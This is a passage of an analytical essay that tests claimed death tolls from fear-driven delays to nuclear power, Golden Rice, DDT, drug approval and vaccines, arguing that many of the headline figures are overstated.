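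The 1.3 million is still a high estimate, because it rests on the assumptions that Chernobyl was the reason for every missing reactor and that nearly all of them would have replaced coal. If they had replaced gas, the toll would be about a tenth as large.

The world has had three major reactor accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, another 7,400 reactor-years would have led to about one more. An accident as bad as Chernobyl might have killed tens of thousands of people, according to the more pessimistic projections. That would make little difference to a toll of 1.3 million, but it would offset a good part of a toll of 130,000.

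New reactors would probably have been safer than old ones. Makarin and his colleagues quote estimates that recent designs should suffer between 3 and 60 cases of core damage per 100 million reactor-years, compared with 1,000 for the previous generation. Because democracies stopped building reactors, they kept old plants running past their planned retirement dates, and the researchers found that older plants have more accidents. This offset some of the safety that people hoped to gain by having fewer reactors.

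### Japan and Germany after Fukushima

After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan and Germany closed reactors that were already paid for and cheap to run. Their decisions are much better tests of what fear can do, because high construction costs can't explain them.

By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped. Two restarted that July and ran for just over a year, but no others restarted until August 2015. Utilities replaced the lost power mainly with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, asked whether people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes as much. They used the fact that some regions had relied on nuclear power much more than others. In the Kansai region, which got 44% of its electricity from reactors, prices rose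 by 29% between January 2011 and December 2014. In Chugoku, which got 3%, they rose by 15%.

The researchers followed Japan's 21 largest cities month by month from 2007 to 2014. When electricity prices rose 10%, households used about 3% less, usually after a month or two. Deaths rose in months with more freezing hours, and rose further when electricity was expensive. The researchers found no such effect in mild weather, as one would expect if cold homes were the cause. The additional deaths were mostly from heart and circulatory disease, which cold is known to aggravate.

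By this estimate, higher prices killed 1,280 people in the 21 cities over four years. These cities have 28% of Japan's population, so Neidell and colleagues put the national toll at more than 4,500. They assume that the rest of the country has the same weather and responds to prices in the same way.

The paper compares this with the harm from the accident itself. Doctors had not yet confirmed any deaths from radiation, and one projection put the eventual number at 130. The evacuation had killed an estimated 1,232 people by March 2015. The paper counts these deaths as part of the accident's toll, but they too resulted from an attempt to avoid radiation, and it is hard to say how many people the evacuation saved.

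The figure of 1,280 is probably somewhat too high an estimate of deaths from the shutdown. It is based on the whole increase in electricity prices, but part of that increase must have come from other causes, such as expensive oil. Prices also rose 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. On the other hand, the study leaves out any deaths from the additional smoke.

It made sense to stop and inspect other plants on the same coasts after a tsunami had destroyed one, so not all of the shutdown was an overreaction. The longer safe reactors stood idle, the stronger the case that fear was the reason.

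Germany closed about half of its reactors after Fukushima, and the resulting deaths came from air pollution. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from the greater risk of death from polluted air. A 2019 version of the paper found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. It put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year, which far exceeded even the largest estimates of the savings from fewer accidents and less waste. *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* (World Nuclear News) reported that version's estimate of 1,100 deaths a year.

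The drop from $12 billion to between €3 billion and €8 billion shows how much such results depend on the method. But after the revision, Jarvis and colleagues still conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

The German toll also supports Kharecha and Hansen's death rates. They estimated that German reactors prevented 117,000 deaths over 39 years, or about 3,000 a year, so closing half of them should cause about 1,500 deaths a year. Jarvis and his colleagues used a different method and estimated 1,100, which is close for estimates of this kind.

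### Jeffries's two to four million

Jeffries claims that the United States would have prevented another two to four million deaths if it had doubled or tripled its number of reactors since the 1970s. Kharecha and Hansen attribute about 1,500 of the world's 4,900 deaths from nuclear power to the United States, or 31%. In their method, deaths caused and deaths prevented both rise with the amount of electricity generated, so American reactors must account for about the same share of the 1.84 million deaths prevented worldwide, which is about 560,000.

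Twice as many reactors would therefore have prevented about 560,000 more deaths by 2009, and three times as many would have prevented about 1.1 million. If the reactors had kept saving lives at the 2000 to 2009 rate until 2025, the totals would be roughly 0.9 million and 1.9 million. Both are less than half of what Jeffries claims, even with assumptions that favor him. They assume that the additional reactors were running from 1971 and kept replacing coal after 2009, when American utilities were already switching from coal to gas.

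Other evidence points to a lower number. A 2010 National Research Council study, which Scientific American cites, found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands more deaths a year. Even 9,000 deaths a year from 1971 to 2025 would total fewer than 500,000, though coal plants were dirtier in earlier decades. Jeffries's range is possible only if coal is at least twice as deadly as in Kharecha and Hansen's central estimate.

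His broader claim is better supported. Fear led governments to shut working reactors, and evidence from Japan and Germany indicates that thousands of people died as a result. In the United States the toll could be in the hundreds of thousands, but that depends on how many of the unbuilt reactors fear prevented, which no study has established. The toll by 2025 would be about 470,000 if fear accounts for half of the reactors in a doubled fleet, but about 90,000 if slow demand and high costs would have stopped nine out of ten of them anyway.

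## Golden Rice and DDT

Researchers can roughly estimate the deaths from missing nuclear plants because they have some idea how many people coal smoke kills. They have less evidence for two other cases with much larger claimed tolls. In Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity*, the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg says that about eight million children died of vitamin A deficiency while opponents of genetically modified (GM) food held up Golden Rice for 12 years, and asks whether those opponents are partly responsible. In Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004), a character says that banning the insecticide DDT caused more than fifty million needless deaths from malaria. Both figures are roughly the number of people the disease killed in those years, not the number the technology would have saved.

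### Vitamin A and the modified rice

The body needs vitamin A for sight and fighting infection. It can make vitamin A from beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, but white rice has none, so children who eat little else are often deficient. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, report that more than 125 million children under five have the deficiency. They estimate that it blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and Jeffries's figure is the top of that range. More than half of those children die within a year of losing their sight.

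Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves, but the process shuts down in the grain. Scientists added two genes to Golden Rice that restart it. The first version had only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. In 2005 Greenpeace argued that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms of rice a day to get enough vitamin A. Supporters replied that this assumed the child got no vitamin A from other food. Later versions contain up to 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram.

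There is good evidence that Golden Rice is safe. Food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States cleared it in 2018. There is less evidence that it would help the children who most need it. In a trial with Chinese children, about half a cup of the rice supplied roughly 60% of the recommended daily vitamin A. But the journal retracted the study in 2015 after a dispute over ethical approval and consent. The children in the trial were also well fed, while severely undernourished children eat very little fat, which the body needs to absorb vitamin A.

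### The 1.4 million life-years

The agricultural economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman made the best-known estimate of the harm caused by the delay. They looked only at India and counted disability-adjusted life-years, which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. They started from an earlier finding that India loses about 2.3 million of these years annually to vitamin A deficiency, including those lost through the deaths of about 71,600 children.

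In the pessimistic scenario they chose, Golden Rice would eventually save about 204,000 healthy years annually, or 9% of the total lost to the deficiency. They then compared two launch dates, discounting future benefits by 3% a year. A launch in 2002 would save 5.57 million healthy years in the long run, and a launch in 2012 would save 4.14 million. The difference is the published loss of 1.42 million, which rises to 2.04 million without discounting.

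Healthy life-years are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into deaths. If the rice reduced child deaths by the same 9% as the rest of the burden, it would have saved about 6,400 Indian children a year, or 64,000 over the decade. That would be a terrible loss, but it is far smaller than eight million.

Wesseler and Zilberman also tried to measure the strength of the opposition. By their estimate, Golden Rice would have brought India net benefits worth $2.76 billion, yet the government had not approved it. They reasoned that officials must have believed it carried some further cost, which nobody could observe directly. To find the smallest cost that would justify waiting, they used

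G = B · (μ + (1 − q)·h) / (μ + h)

where:

- B is the net benefit of $2.76 billion.
- μ is the discount rate, 2.955% in continuous time.
- q is the chance that the feared cost turns out not to exist, which they set at 50%.
- h is the rate at which the answer arrives. They set it at 0.1 a year, which means an average wait of ten years.

The fraction is 0.61, so officials must have feared a cost of at least $1.7 billion, or about $199 million a year for ten years. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this sum as an indicator of the opposition's economic power.

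The formula's weakness is that it calculates the cost from the delay itself, without measuring what campaigners did or what officials thought. If India had no Golden Rice because plant breeders had not finished it, the formula would still give $1.7 billion, and the same people would be blamed.

The estimate therefore depends on whether farmers could have had the seed in 2002. Wesseler and Zilberman say that developers expected the first commercial varieties by then and that regulation was the main obstacle. David Ropeik repeated the estimate in Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* and wrote that the rice was ready except for regulatory approval. But the only Golden Rice in 2002 was the weak first version, and even Jeffries dates a useful version to 2005.

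### Trouble in the test plots

Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist who studies rice farming in the Philippines, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher at the University of Sussex, studied what happened at the institutes developing Golden Rice. Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* reports that Stone concluded "GMO opponents have not been the problem". In 2016, he said, the rice was still failing in test plots, and nobody had yet applied to the Philippine regulator for approval to grow it.

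Golden Rice still needed years of breeding after scientists added the genes to one rice plant. The seeds that reached the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in 2001 were of a type that American farmers grow, so breeders had to cross them repeatedly with varieties suited to Asian fields. They harvested the first outdoor crop in 2004 and ran field trials of their most promising line from 2011 to 2013. More than 14 years after they started, their best plants still yielded less than otherwise identical rice without the added genes, so poor farmers had little reason to plant them.

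Critics of the activists often mention that they destroyed a test plot in 2013. Stone called the destruction a dubious form of protest but thought it unlikely to have delayed approval, since it was one small plot among many. He had argued early on that Golden Rice deserved a chance, so he is hard to dismiss as an enemy of the technology.

Stone's opponents reasonably reply that fear can slow breeding as well as approval. Wesseler and Zilberman see no evidence that the antibiotic-resistance genes used to pick out modified plants do any harm, but they point out that regulators prefer developers to remove them, which takes substantial time and effort. Nobody has worked out how many of the lost years came from such rules. Genetic Literacy Project's *Activists played ‘no role’ in delaying Golden Rice’?* (2016) also disputes Stone's account and accuses critics of seeming to relish every setback.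 In *Golden Rice: no progress to be seen. Do we still need it?* (2016), Wesseler and Zilberman answered their critics and kept their main conclusion, though they now blamed "misguided regulations" for the loss of millions of healthy life-years.

Even once it was finished, Golden Rice would also have had to reach the children who needed it. *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020), from Washington University in St. Louis, describes another study that Stone co-authored. The study found that most families at risk of vitamin A deficiency could not grow the rice themselves, often because they had no rice land, and that most commercial farmers would not grow it. Meanwhile, the Philippines was reducing the deficiency in other ways, including supplements and fortified foods. The share of children affected fell from 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008. Such programs have not solved the problem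 everywhere, as Wesseler and Zilberman point out, but Golden Rice could save fewer children where they work well.

### From approval to a court ban

The case against Golden Rice's opponents is much stronger for recent years. The Philippines approved the crop for commercial growing in July 2021, and farmers began planting it in the 2022 wet season. According to the Australian National University, the project team started planting in seven provinces and supplied the rice to school and emergency feeding programs.

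On April 17, 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the permit and ordered commercial growing to stop. Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and non-governmental organizations, had brought the case, which also covered an insect-resistant eggplant. Bautista's *CA stops GMO production* reports that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. The court used this phrase, which also appears in the Rio Declaration, to halt a crop that several regulators had found safe to eat.

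The Philippine government wanted to go ahead, although Jeffries describes the ruling as the Philippines rolling back its own approval. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) refers to Supreme Court rulings that had exposed flaws in the biosafety rules, but does not give their dates or outcomes.

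In Bangladesh, officials have not reached a decision on Golden Rice. Banglanews24 reported that an application from November 2017 was still pending six years later. Context's *Why do environmentalists oppose genetically modified Golden Rice?* links the delay to resistance to GM crops and warns that the Philippine ruling could prolong it.

These delays came after breeders had a variety ready to submit, so poor yields in earlier trials can't explain them. If the rice works as its developers hope, the delays are good examples of a false alarm. Wesseler and Zilberman cite an older estimate that Golden Rice would bring the Philippines net benefits of $16 million to $88 million a year. That range is a rough guide to what the court's ban may be costing, but it assumes that enough people would grow and eat the rice.

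Opposition has not stopped GM crops in general, even in the Philippines, where farmers grow GM corn on 741,000 hectares. *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), published by ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, reports that regulators approved a GM rice high in iron and zinc in April 2026. The rice is meant to supply 30% to 50% of the iron and zinc that preschool children and pregnant or breastfeeding women need. MASIPAG wants the government to suspend it too. A safety test could answer the network's fears about health and biodiversity, but not its other objections, that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages and that farmers will fall into debt if corporations own their seeds.

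### DDT and the bans

DDT raises a different problem, because it had already saved a great many people before governments restricted it. Health workers spray it on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after biting, and one treatment can last six months. From the 1940s, spraying helped eliminate malaria from southern Europe and reduced it sharply in much of Asia and Latin America. Farmers used far more DDT on crops than health workers did on walls. In *Silent Spring* (1962), the American biologist Rachel Carson described how it built up in the food chain and killed wildlife.

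Donald Roberts, a specialist in tropical diseases, and Richard Tren, an economist and campaigner against malaria, make the serious case against Carson in *The Excellent Powder* (2010). They argue that her book began a movement that exaggerated the dangers of DDT and turned aid agencies against spraying houses, and that people in poor countries died as a result. In an earlier article for Prospect magazine, *Rehabilitating Carson* (2008), the economist John Quiggin and the computer scientist Tim Lambert defended her, arguing that there was never a worldwide ban on using DDT against malaria and that the real setback was resistance among mosquitoes.

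Quiggin and Lambert are right about the law. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of DDT in 1972, but the order applied only within the United States, which had eliminated malaria about twenty years earlier. It made an exception for public health and let manufacturers keep exporting DDT. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, restricts DDT worldwide but lets countries use it against disease-carrying insects where they have no safe, effective and affordable alternative. Carson wrote that "no responsible person contends that insect-borne disease should be ignored". She wanted less spraying, partly because heavy use breeds resistant insects.

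Resistance was already a problem when she wrote. Scientists had found DDT-resistant malaria mosquitoes in Greece in the early 1950s. Spraying crops exposes huge numbers of mosquitoes to the chemical, and in parts of Central America and India resistance was worst around cotton fields. Restrictions on farm use may therefore have saved lives by keeping DDT effective for longer. However, Roberts's experiments indicate that DDT also repels mosquitoes, so a sprayed house gives some protection even against mosquitoes that DDT no longer kills.

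Sri Lanka is the most common example of what happens when a country stops spraying DDT. It had close to three million cases of malaria in 1946 and only 17 in 1963. The government then ended routine spraying, and by 1969 there were more than half a million cases. The American ban could not have caused this resurgence, since it came three years after the peak. Sri Lanka stopped because malaria had almost disappeared, and the international eradication plan called for countries at that stage to move from spraying to surveillance. When the disease returned, the country went back to DDT, found that it no longer worked well enough, and began switching to another insecticide, malathion, in the mid-1970s. The resurgence shows that stopping too early can be disastrous, but fear of DDT did little to cause it.

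India never stopped using DDT for malaria control, and malaria came back there too. Reported cases fell to about 100,000 a year in the early 1960s and rose to more than six million in 1976. In most of tropical Africa, where malaria kills the most people, the eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s never got beyond pilot projects, so most African countries had no large spraying program for a ban to end.

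### Pressure without a ban

Roberts and Tren's argument doesn't depend on a legal ban, because many poor countries relied on foreign money for malaria control and donors could stop them using DDT by refusing to pay for it. In the late 1990s the environmental group WWF called for a worldwide phase-out by 2007. The US aid agency did little to support DDT spraying until 2006, the year the World Health Organization publicly endorsed wider use of indoor spraying, including with DDT. Malaria scientists who campaigned against a complete ban helped secure the exemption in the Stockholm Convention.

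In *DDT, Global Strategies, and a Malaria Control Crisis in South America* (1997), Roberts and colleagues tried to measure the effect of reduced spraying. They found that malaria in the Americas stayed low until the late 1970s, then grew rapidly as countries sprayed fewer houses. Countries that had recently ended their programs reported large increases between 1993 and 1995, while Ecuador, which had increased its use of DDT, reported a 61% fall.

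This is good evidence that spraying houses works. It is weaker evidence about the effect of fear, because governments also cut spraying to save money and international policy had moved towards treating patients. Settlers were also moving into the Amazon, where they were more likely to catch malaria. Most malaria in the Americas comes from a parasite that makes people very ill but kills far fewer of them than the main African parasite, so even a large rise in cases in the Americas adds relatively few deaths.

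### South Africa's return to DDT

South Africa provides the strongest evidence for Roberts and Tren. It had sprayed houses with DDT for decades and kept malaria confined to a strip along its northern and eastern borders. In 1996 it changed to pyrethroids, a newer class of insecticide. Officials were worried about the environment and about DDT in breast milk, and residents disliked the stains it left on their walls. Four years later they brought DDT back. The approximate numbers of cases that the health authorities recorded were:

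| Year | Malaria cases | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 8,800 | Houses still sprayed with DDT |
| 1996 | 27,000 | Switch to pyrethroids; heavy rains |
| 1999 | 51,000 | Resistant mosquitoes found in sprayed houses |
| 2000 | 65,000 | Floods; DDT returns |
| 2001 | 26,000 | New drug in KwaZulu-Natal, the worst-hit province |
| 2002 | 16,000 | DDT and the new drug both in use |

The mosquitoes are better evidence than the dates. DDT had driven *Anopheles funestus*, one of Africa's most dangerous malaria mosquitoes, out of South Africa by the 1950s. Hargreaves and colleagues (2000) found it again in KwaZulu-Natal, inside houses sprayed with pyrethroids. The mosquitoes were resistant to pyrethroids, but DDT still killed them. The switch to pyrethroids therefore very likely caused part of the epidemic, and the return to DDT very likely helped end it.

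It is much harder to say how large that part was, because the parasite had become resistant to the standard drug, which by 2000 was failing in most of the patients tested in KwaZulu-Natal. Untreated or badly treated patients stay infectious for longer, so the disease would have spread even with perfect spraying. The province introduced a new drug combination in early 2001, while a joint program with neighboring countries began spraying houses in southern Mozambique, mainly with a different insecticide. Cases in KwaZulu-Natal fell from about 42,000 in 2000 to under 10,000 in 2001. Barnes and colleagues (2005) credited both the new drug and better mosquito control.

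The case also counts against the claim that DDT was banned. South Africa needed no one's permission to return to DDT and did so within four years. Roberts and Tren can reply that South Africa paid for its own program and many of its neighbors couldn't. To show that donor pressure killed people on a large scale, they would need evidence from countries that wanted to spray DDT, had mosquitoes it still worked on, and went without it because nobody would pay.

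### How the assumptions change the tolls

The table compares some of the published tolls with what the same figures give under a narrower assumption.

| Case | Assumption | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Rice, worldwide, 12 years | It would have saved every child who died of the deficiency | 8 million deaths |
| | It would have prevented 9% of those deaths, as in the Indian estimate | About 700,000 deaths |
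| Golden Rice, India, to 2012 | Ready in 2002 | 1.4 million healthy life-years |
| | Ready in 2005 | About 950,000 healthy life-years |
| | Not ready before 2012 | None |
| DDT, worldwide | It would have prevented nearly all malaria deaths after 1972 | More than 50 million deaths |
| DDT, South Africa, 1996 to 2001 | The switch caused the whole epidemic | Somewhat over 1,000 deaths |

The estimated death toll for Golden Rice depends most on the start date. The figure of 700,000 is still too high if the rice was not ready for most of those 12 years. Many children with vitamin A deficiency also live in parts of Africa where people eat little rice. An estimate that counted from 2017, when Bangladesh received the application to approve Golden Rice, would be much easier to defend, but nobody has published one.

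The range for DDT is so wide because the two rows describe different events. South Africa's toll covers one country that stopped using DDT while it still worked. For the toll to reach fifty million, DDT would have had to end malaria across tropical Africa, without mosquitoes becoming resistant, in countries that had never managed to spray most of their houses. The true toll of donor pressure lies somewhere between the two, and an estimate of it would have to account for what people used instead of DDT. Bhatt and colleagues (2015) estimated that malaria control prevented 663 million cases in Africa between 2000 and 2015, and that insecticide-treated bed nets, which contain no DDT, accounted for 68% of the cases prevented. If donors had paid for such nets in the 1980s, many of the people in Crichton's total would have survived without DDT.

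## Slow approval of medicines and fear of vaccines

People who say that slowing AI would kill patients are mostly thinking of new medicines. Governments have delayed medicines for decades, so the record of those delays is a closer guide to the harm from slowing AI than the history of reactors or rice. Some delays came from rules that require companies to test a drug before selling it, and others came from public fear of vaccines that doctors were already using.

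### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

In the late 1950s, doctors in Europe began giving pregnant women thalidomide, a sedative that also eased morning sickness. It damaged babies in the womb, and thousands were born with short or missing limbs. Very few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug. West Germany had several thousand affected babies and about a quarter as many births as the United States. On that rough comparison, prompt approval could have harmed 10,000 American children or more.

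Congress had spent years investigating the drug industry's prices and advertising without passing a law. After thalidomide, it passed one almost at once and unanimously. Companies already had to show that a drug was safe, and the 1962 law also required them to prove that it worked.

In an article quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, the economists Charles Hooper and David Henderson call this a second and bigger tragedy. They say the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the first one, and that it has caused deaths for six decades because companies developed fewer good drugs. They are right that a test of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. But the law also gave the FDA more control over experiments on patients, and most of the American victims' mothers had taken pills that the manufacturer gave doctors for a supposed trial.

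### The drug lag

After 1962, new medicines often reached American patients years after they reached Europeans, a gap critics called the drug lag. According to the Cato Institute, approvals of innovative drugs fell from an average of 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s. By 1976, a new drug cost 10 to 20 times as much to develop as in the early 1960s, and development took most of a decade instead of a couple of years.

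In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the first careful estimate of the harm, which Mulligan (2021) summarizes in *Peltzman Revisited*. He calculated that the law cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. The number also fell by 54% relative to Britain, so a worldwide shortage of ideas can't explain much of the drop.

The law was meant to reduce the number of new drugs if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that new drugs had become better. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective were more common before 1963, but they made up a slightly larger share of sales afterwards. If the FDA was now screening out ineffective drugs, doctors should also have abandoned fewer new ones, but new drugs held their sales no better than before. Peltzman concluded that the law harmed consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions.

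Sales are a doubtful measure of whether a drug works, because many patients recover anyway and credit the drug. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products from before 1962, it judged about 1,000 ineffective. Peltzman's evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs is much stronger than the evidence that the missing drugs would have been good. The result is also measured in money, so it doesn't show how many people died.

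According to Econlib, the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from dangerous sedatives during five years in which Britain had a safer one, nitrazepam. His better-known estimate was that practolol, a beta-blocker, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Beta-blockers slow the heart and can prevent a second heart attack.

Popular versions go further. The Patriot Post (2011) says the FDA held back beta-blockers because they had caused cancer in animals, then approved one in 1981 and boasted that it might save up to 17,000 lives a year. It concludes that as many as 100,000 people might have died during the delay. That estimate is 17,000 multiplied by about six years, so it assumes every suitable patient would have taken the drug from the mid-1970s.

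The history of the drugs makes 100,000 hard to believe. Practolol damaged some patients' eyes and caused severe scarring in the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The FDA's 1981 approval was for timolol, and the large Norwegian trial showing that timolol saves heart attack patients was not published until that April. American doctors also had another beta-blocker, propranolol, from the late 1960s, and could prescribe it for uses the FDA had not approved. Some patients probably did die because treatment was delayed, but for much of the six years no one had convincing evidence of the benefit.

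Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner at the time, conceded that the lag existed, according to Time's *Medicine*. Wardell and his colleague Louis Lasagna wanted the agency to focus less on testing before sale and to monitor drugs more closely afterwards. They argued that widespread harm had appeared only after drugs were on the market.

### Faster reviews and Vioxx

In 1992 Congress let drug companies pay fees to the FDA in return for review deadlines of six to ten months for most applications. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the resulting earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that at most 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. They called the second figure an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to the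 faster reviews and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

The bound was nevertheless far too low because it undercounted deaths from one drug, Vioxx. Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and his colleagues took their figure of 1,349 Vioxx deaths from reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA. Few people would have reported such a death, because heart attacks are common among older people and a doctor treating one had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

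David Graham, a drug safety specialist at the FDA, used medical records instead. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), he and his colleagues followed Californian patients who had taken Vioxx or similar painkillers, and found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease. The odds were 59% higher for patients on Vioxx than for those on its main rival, celecoxib, and 3.6 times as high at large doses. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the 59% increase could really be anything from 10% to 132%. The results implied 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases across all American prescriptions.

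The number of deaths depends on how many of those cases were fatal. The fatality rate was 44% nationally and 27% among the patients in the study. The table uses both rates, along with Philipson and colleagues' assumption that each fatal heart attack took 16.2 years of life.

| Effect | Deaths | Life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from faster reviews | | 140,000 to 310,000 |
| Loss from all withdrawn drugs, by Philipson and colleagues' upper bound | | 56,000 |
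| Loss from Vioxx alone, if 27% of cases were fatal | 24,000 to 38,000 | 386,000 to 615,000 |
| Loss from Vioxx alone, if 44% were fatal | 39,000 to 62,000 | 627,000 to 998,000 |

On either assumption, Vioxx took more years of life than all the faster reviews had saved. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, objected that "these are not real deaths" because they came from a mathematical model. Every estimate of deaths from the drug lag also comes from a model, since nobody can name those victims either.

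Faster reviews are less clearly to blame. The trial that first showed the excess of heart attacks finished in 2000, after the FDA had approved Vioxx, so a few more months of review would probably not have caught the problem. The late response to that trial was the worse failure, and the kind Wardell and Lasagna had wanted the FDA to guard against. Merck suggested that the result arose because naproxen, the comparison drug, protected the heart. Graham and his colleagues found no such protection, but by then Vioxx had been on sale for four more years.

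### How strict approval should be

Whether the FDA is too cautious may depend on the disease. In a typical trial, regulators accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that such thresholds came from manufacturing, where inspectors used them to check the quality of goods. There is no reason the same number should suit every disease.

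They looked for the threshold that does patients the least harm overall. In simplified form, the quantity to minimize is

expected harm = p · α · H + (1 − p) · β · B

where:

- p is the chance, before the trial, that the drug is useless.
- α is the chance of approving a useless drug.
- β is the chance of rejecting one that works.
- H is the harm a useless drug does through its side effects.
- B is the benefit patients lose when regulators reject a good drug.

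In a trial of a given size, lowering α raises β. If a disease is nearly always fatal and has no treatment, B is much larger than H, so regulators should accept a higher α. The full model also includes harm to patients during the trial and calculates the best number of participants. H and B come from data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States.

The figures below for two cancers come from the final version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019). The figures for the other two diseases come from the 2015 version.

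| Disease | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23.9% to 27.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Heart disease caused by high blood pressure | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% to 1.5% |

The usual 2.5% threshold is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. Relaxing it can harm patients even when the disease is among the deadliest. At 27.8%, regulators would approve 278 of every 1,000 useless drugs, and some patients with months to live would spend that time taking them.

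The FDA already has some flexibility. It can accept a greater risk of failure for patients who have run out of other treatments, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. But it still relies heavily on the standard threshold. In January 2026 the agency issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. The blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) expresses disappointment that the first approach in the guidance is to adjust these trials to the usual rate of false approvals.

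Free-market groups estimate the gains from faster approval in the trillions of dollars. Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* reports a claim by Unleash Prosperity that cutting one year from the process would be worth more than $10 trillion. The group blames the delay on tests of effectiveness rather than safety. Since the FDA decides most applications within ten months, nearly all of that year would have to come from shortening trials. Trials would also delay any cure that AI discovered. The Manhattan Institute valued earlier access to three classes of drugs, including the combination therapy that made HIV survivable, but it chose them because they were great successes, and a regulator deciding how long to test a drug doesn't yet know whether it will succeed.

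### Whooping cough

Fear played a more direct part in the vaccine scares of the 1970s. Whooping cough is most dangerous to babies, and by then vaccination had made it rare in many rich countries. As people forgot the disease, they paid more attention to the vaccine's side effects.

Gangarosa, Galazka and colleagues (1998), in *Impact of Anti-Vaccine Movements on Pertussis Control*, compared four countries that kept vaccinating with eight where opposition disrupted the program. Whooping cough was 10 to 100 times less common in the first group. They describe what happened in three of the others:

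- **Japan.** In 1974 there were few cases and no deaths. After two infants died within a day of vaccination, the health ministry stopped using the vaccine, then allowed it only for children over two. The share of infants vaccinated fell from nearly 80% to 10% in two years. In 1979 an epidemic caused more than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths.
- **Britain.** A 1974 report blamed the vaccine for 36 neurological reactions, and months of press and television coverage followed. The health authorities refused to withdraw the vaccine, but many parents refused to use it, and epidemics followed.
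- **Sweden.** Coverage fell from 90% in 1974 to 12% in 1979, when doctors abandoned the vaccine to wait for a better one. In the early 1980s more than 3% of children under five caught the disease each year.

Comparisons between countries exaggerate the effect of the scares, because some of the eight had other reasons for low vaccination. In West Germany only 11% of children had the vaccine, largely because doctors considered whooping cough a normal childhood illness. In parts of Italy only one pediatrician in five recommended the vaccine, although most mothers said they would follow their pediatrician's advice. Swedish doctors also had some reason to doubt the vaccine, since cases were already rising and some were in vaccinated children. The sudden changes in Japan and Britain are better evidence, because whooping cough returned when vaccination fell and declined again when vaccination recovered.

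Gangarosa and his colleagues think the scares may have caused hundreds of thousands of cases and tens of thousands of complications such as pneumonia and seizures, but they give no total for deaths. Gavi's *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare* refers to many tens of unnecessary deaths. These tolls are much smaller than those claimed for nuclear power or DDT, partly because rich countries could treat most of the children who fell ill. Where hospitals are scarce, the same loss of confidence would kill many more. The Bulletin of the World Health Organization (2008) put deaths from whooping cough at 300,000 a year worldwide.

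Parents had some reason to worry. The old whooping cough vaccine often caused fever and distress, and in 1955 thousands of Americans had developed polio after Cutter Laboratories released a polio vaccine that contained live virus. Severe reactions to the whooping cough vaccine proved too rare for researchers to measure, but the scares encouraged companies to develop a gentler version and governments to compensate injured children. Japan began using the new version in 1981, and whooping cough cases fell sharply.

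### The AstraZeneca suspensions

In March 2021, European regulators learned of about 30 cases of blood clots among five million people who had received AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine. By March 16, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, 17 EU countries had stopped using it. Two days later the European Medicines Agency declared that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed using it within about a week.

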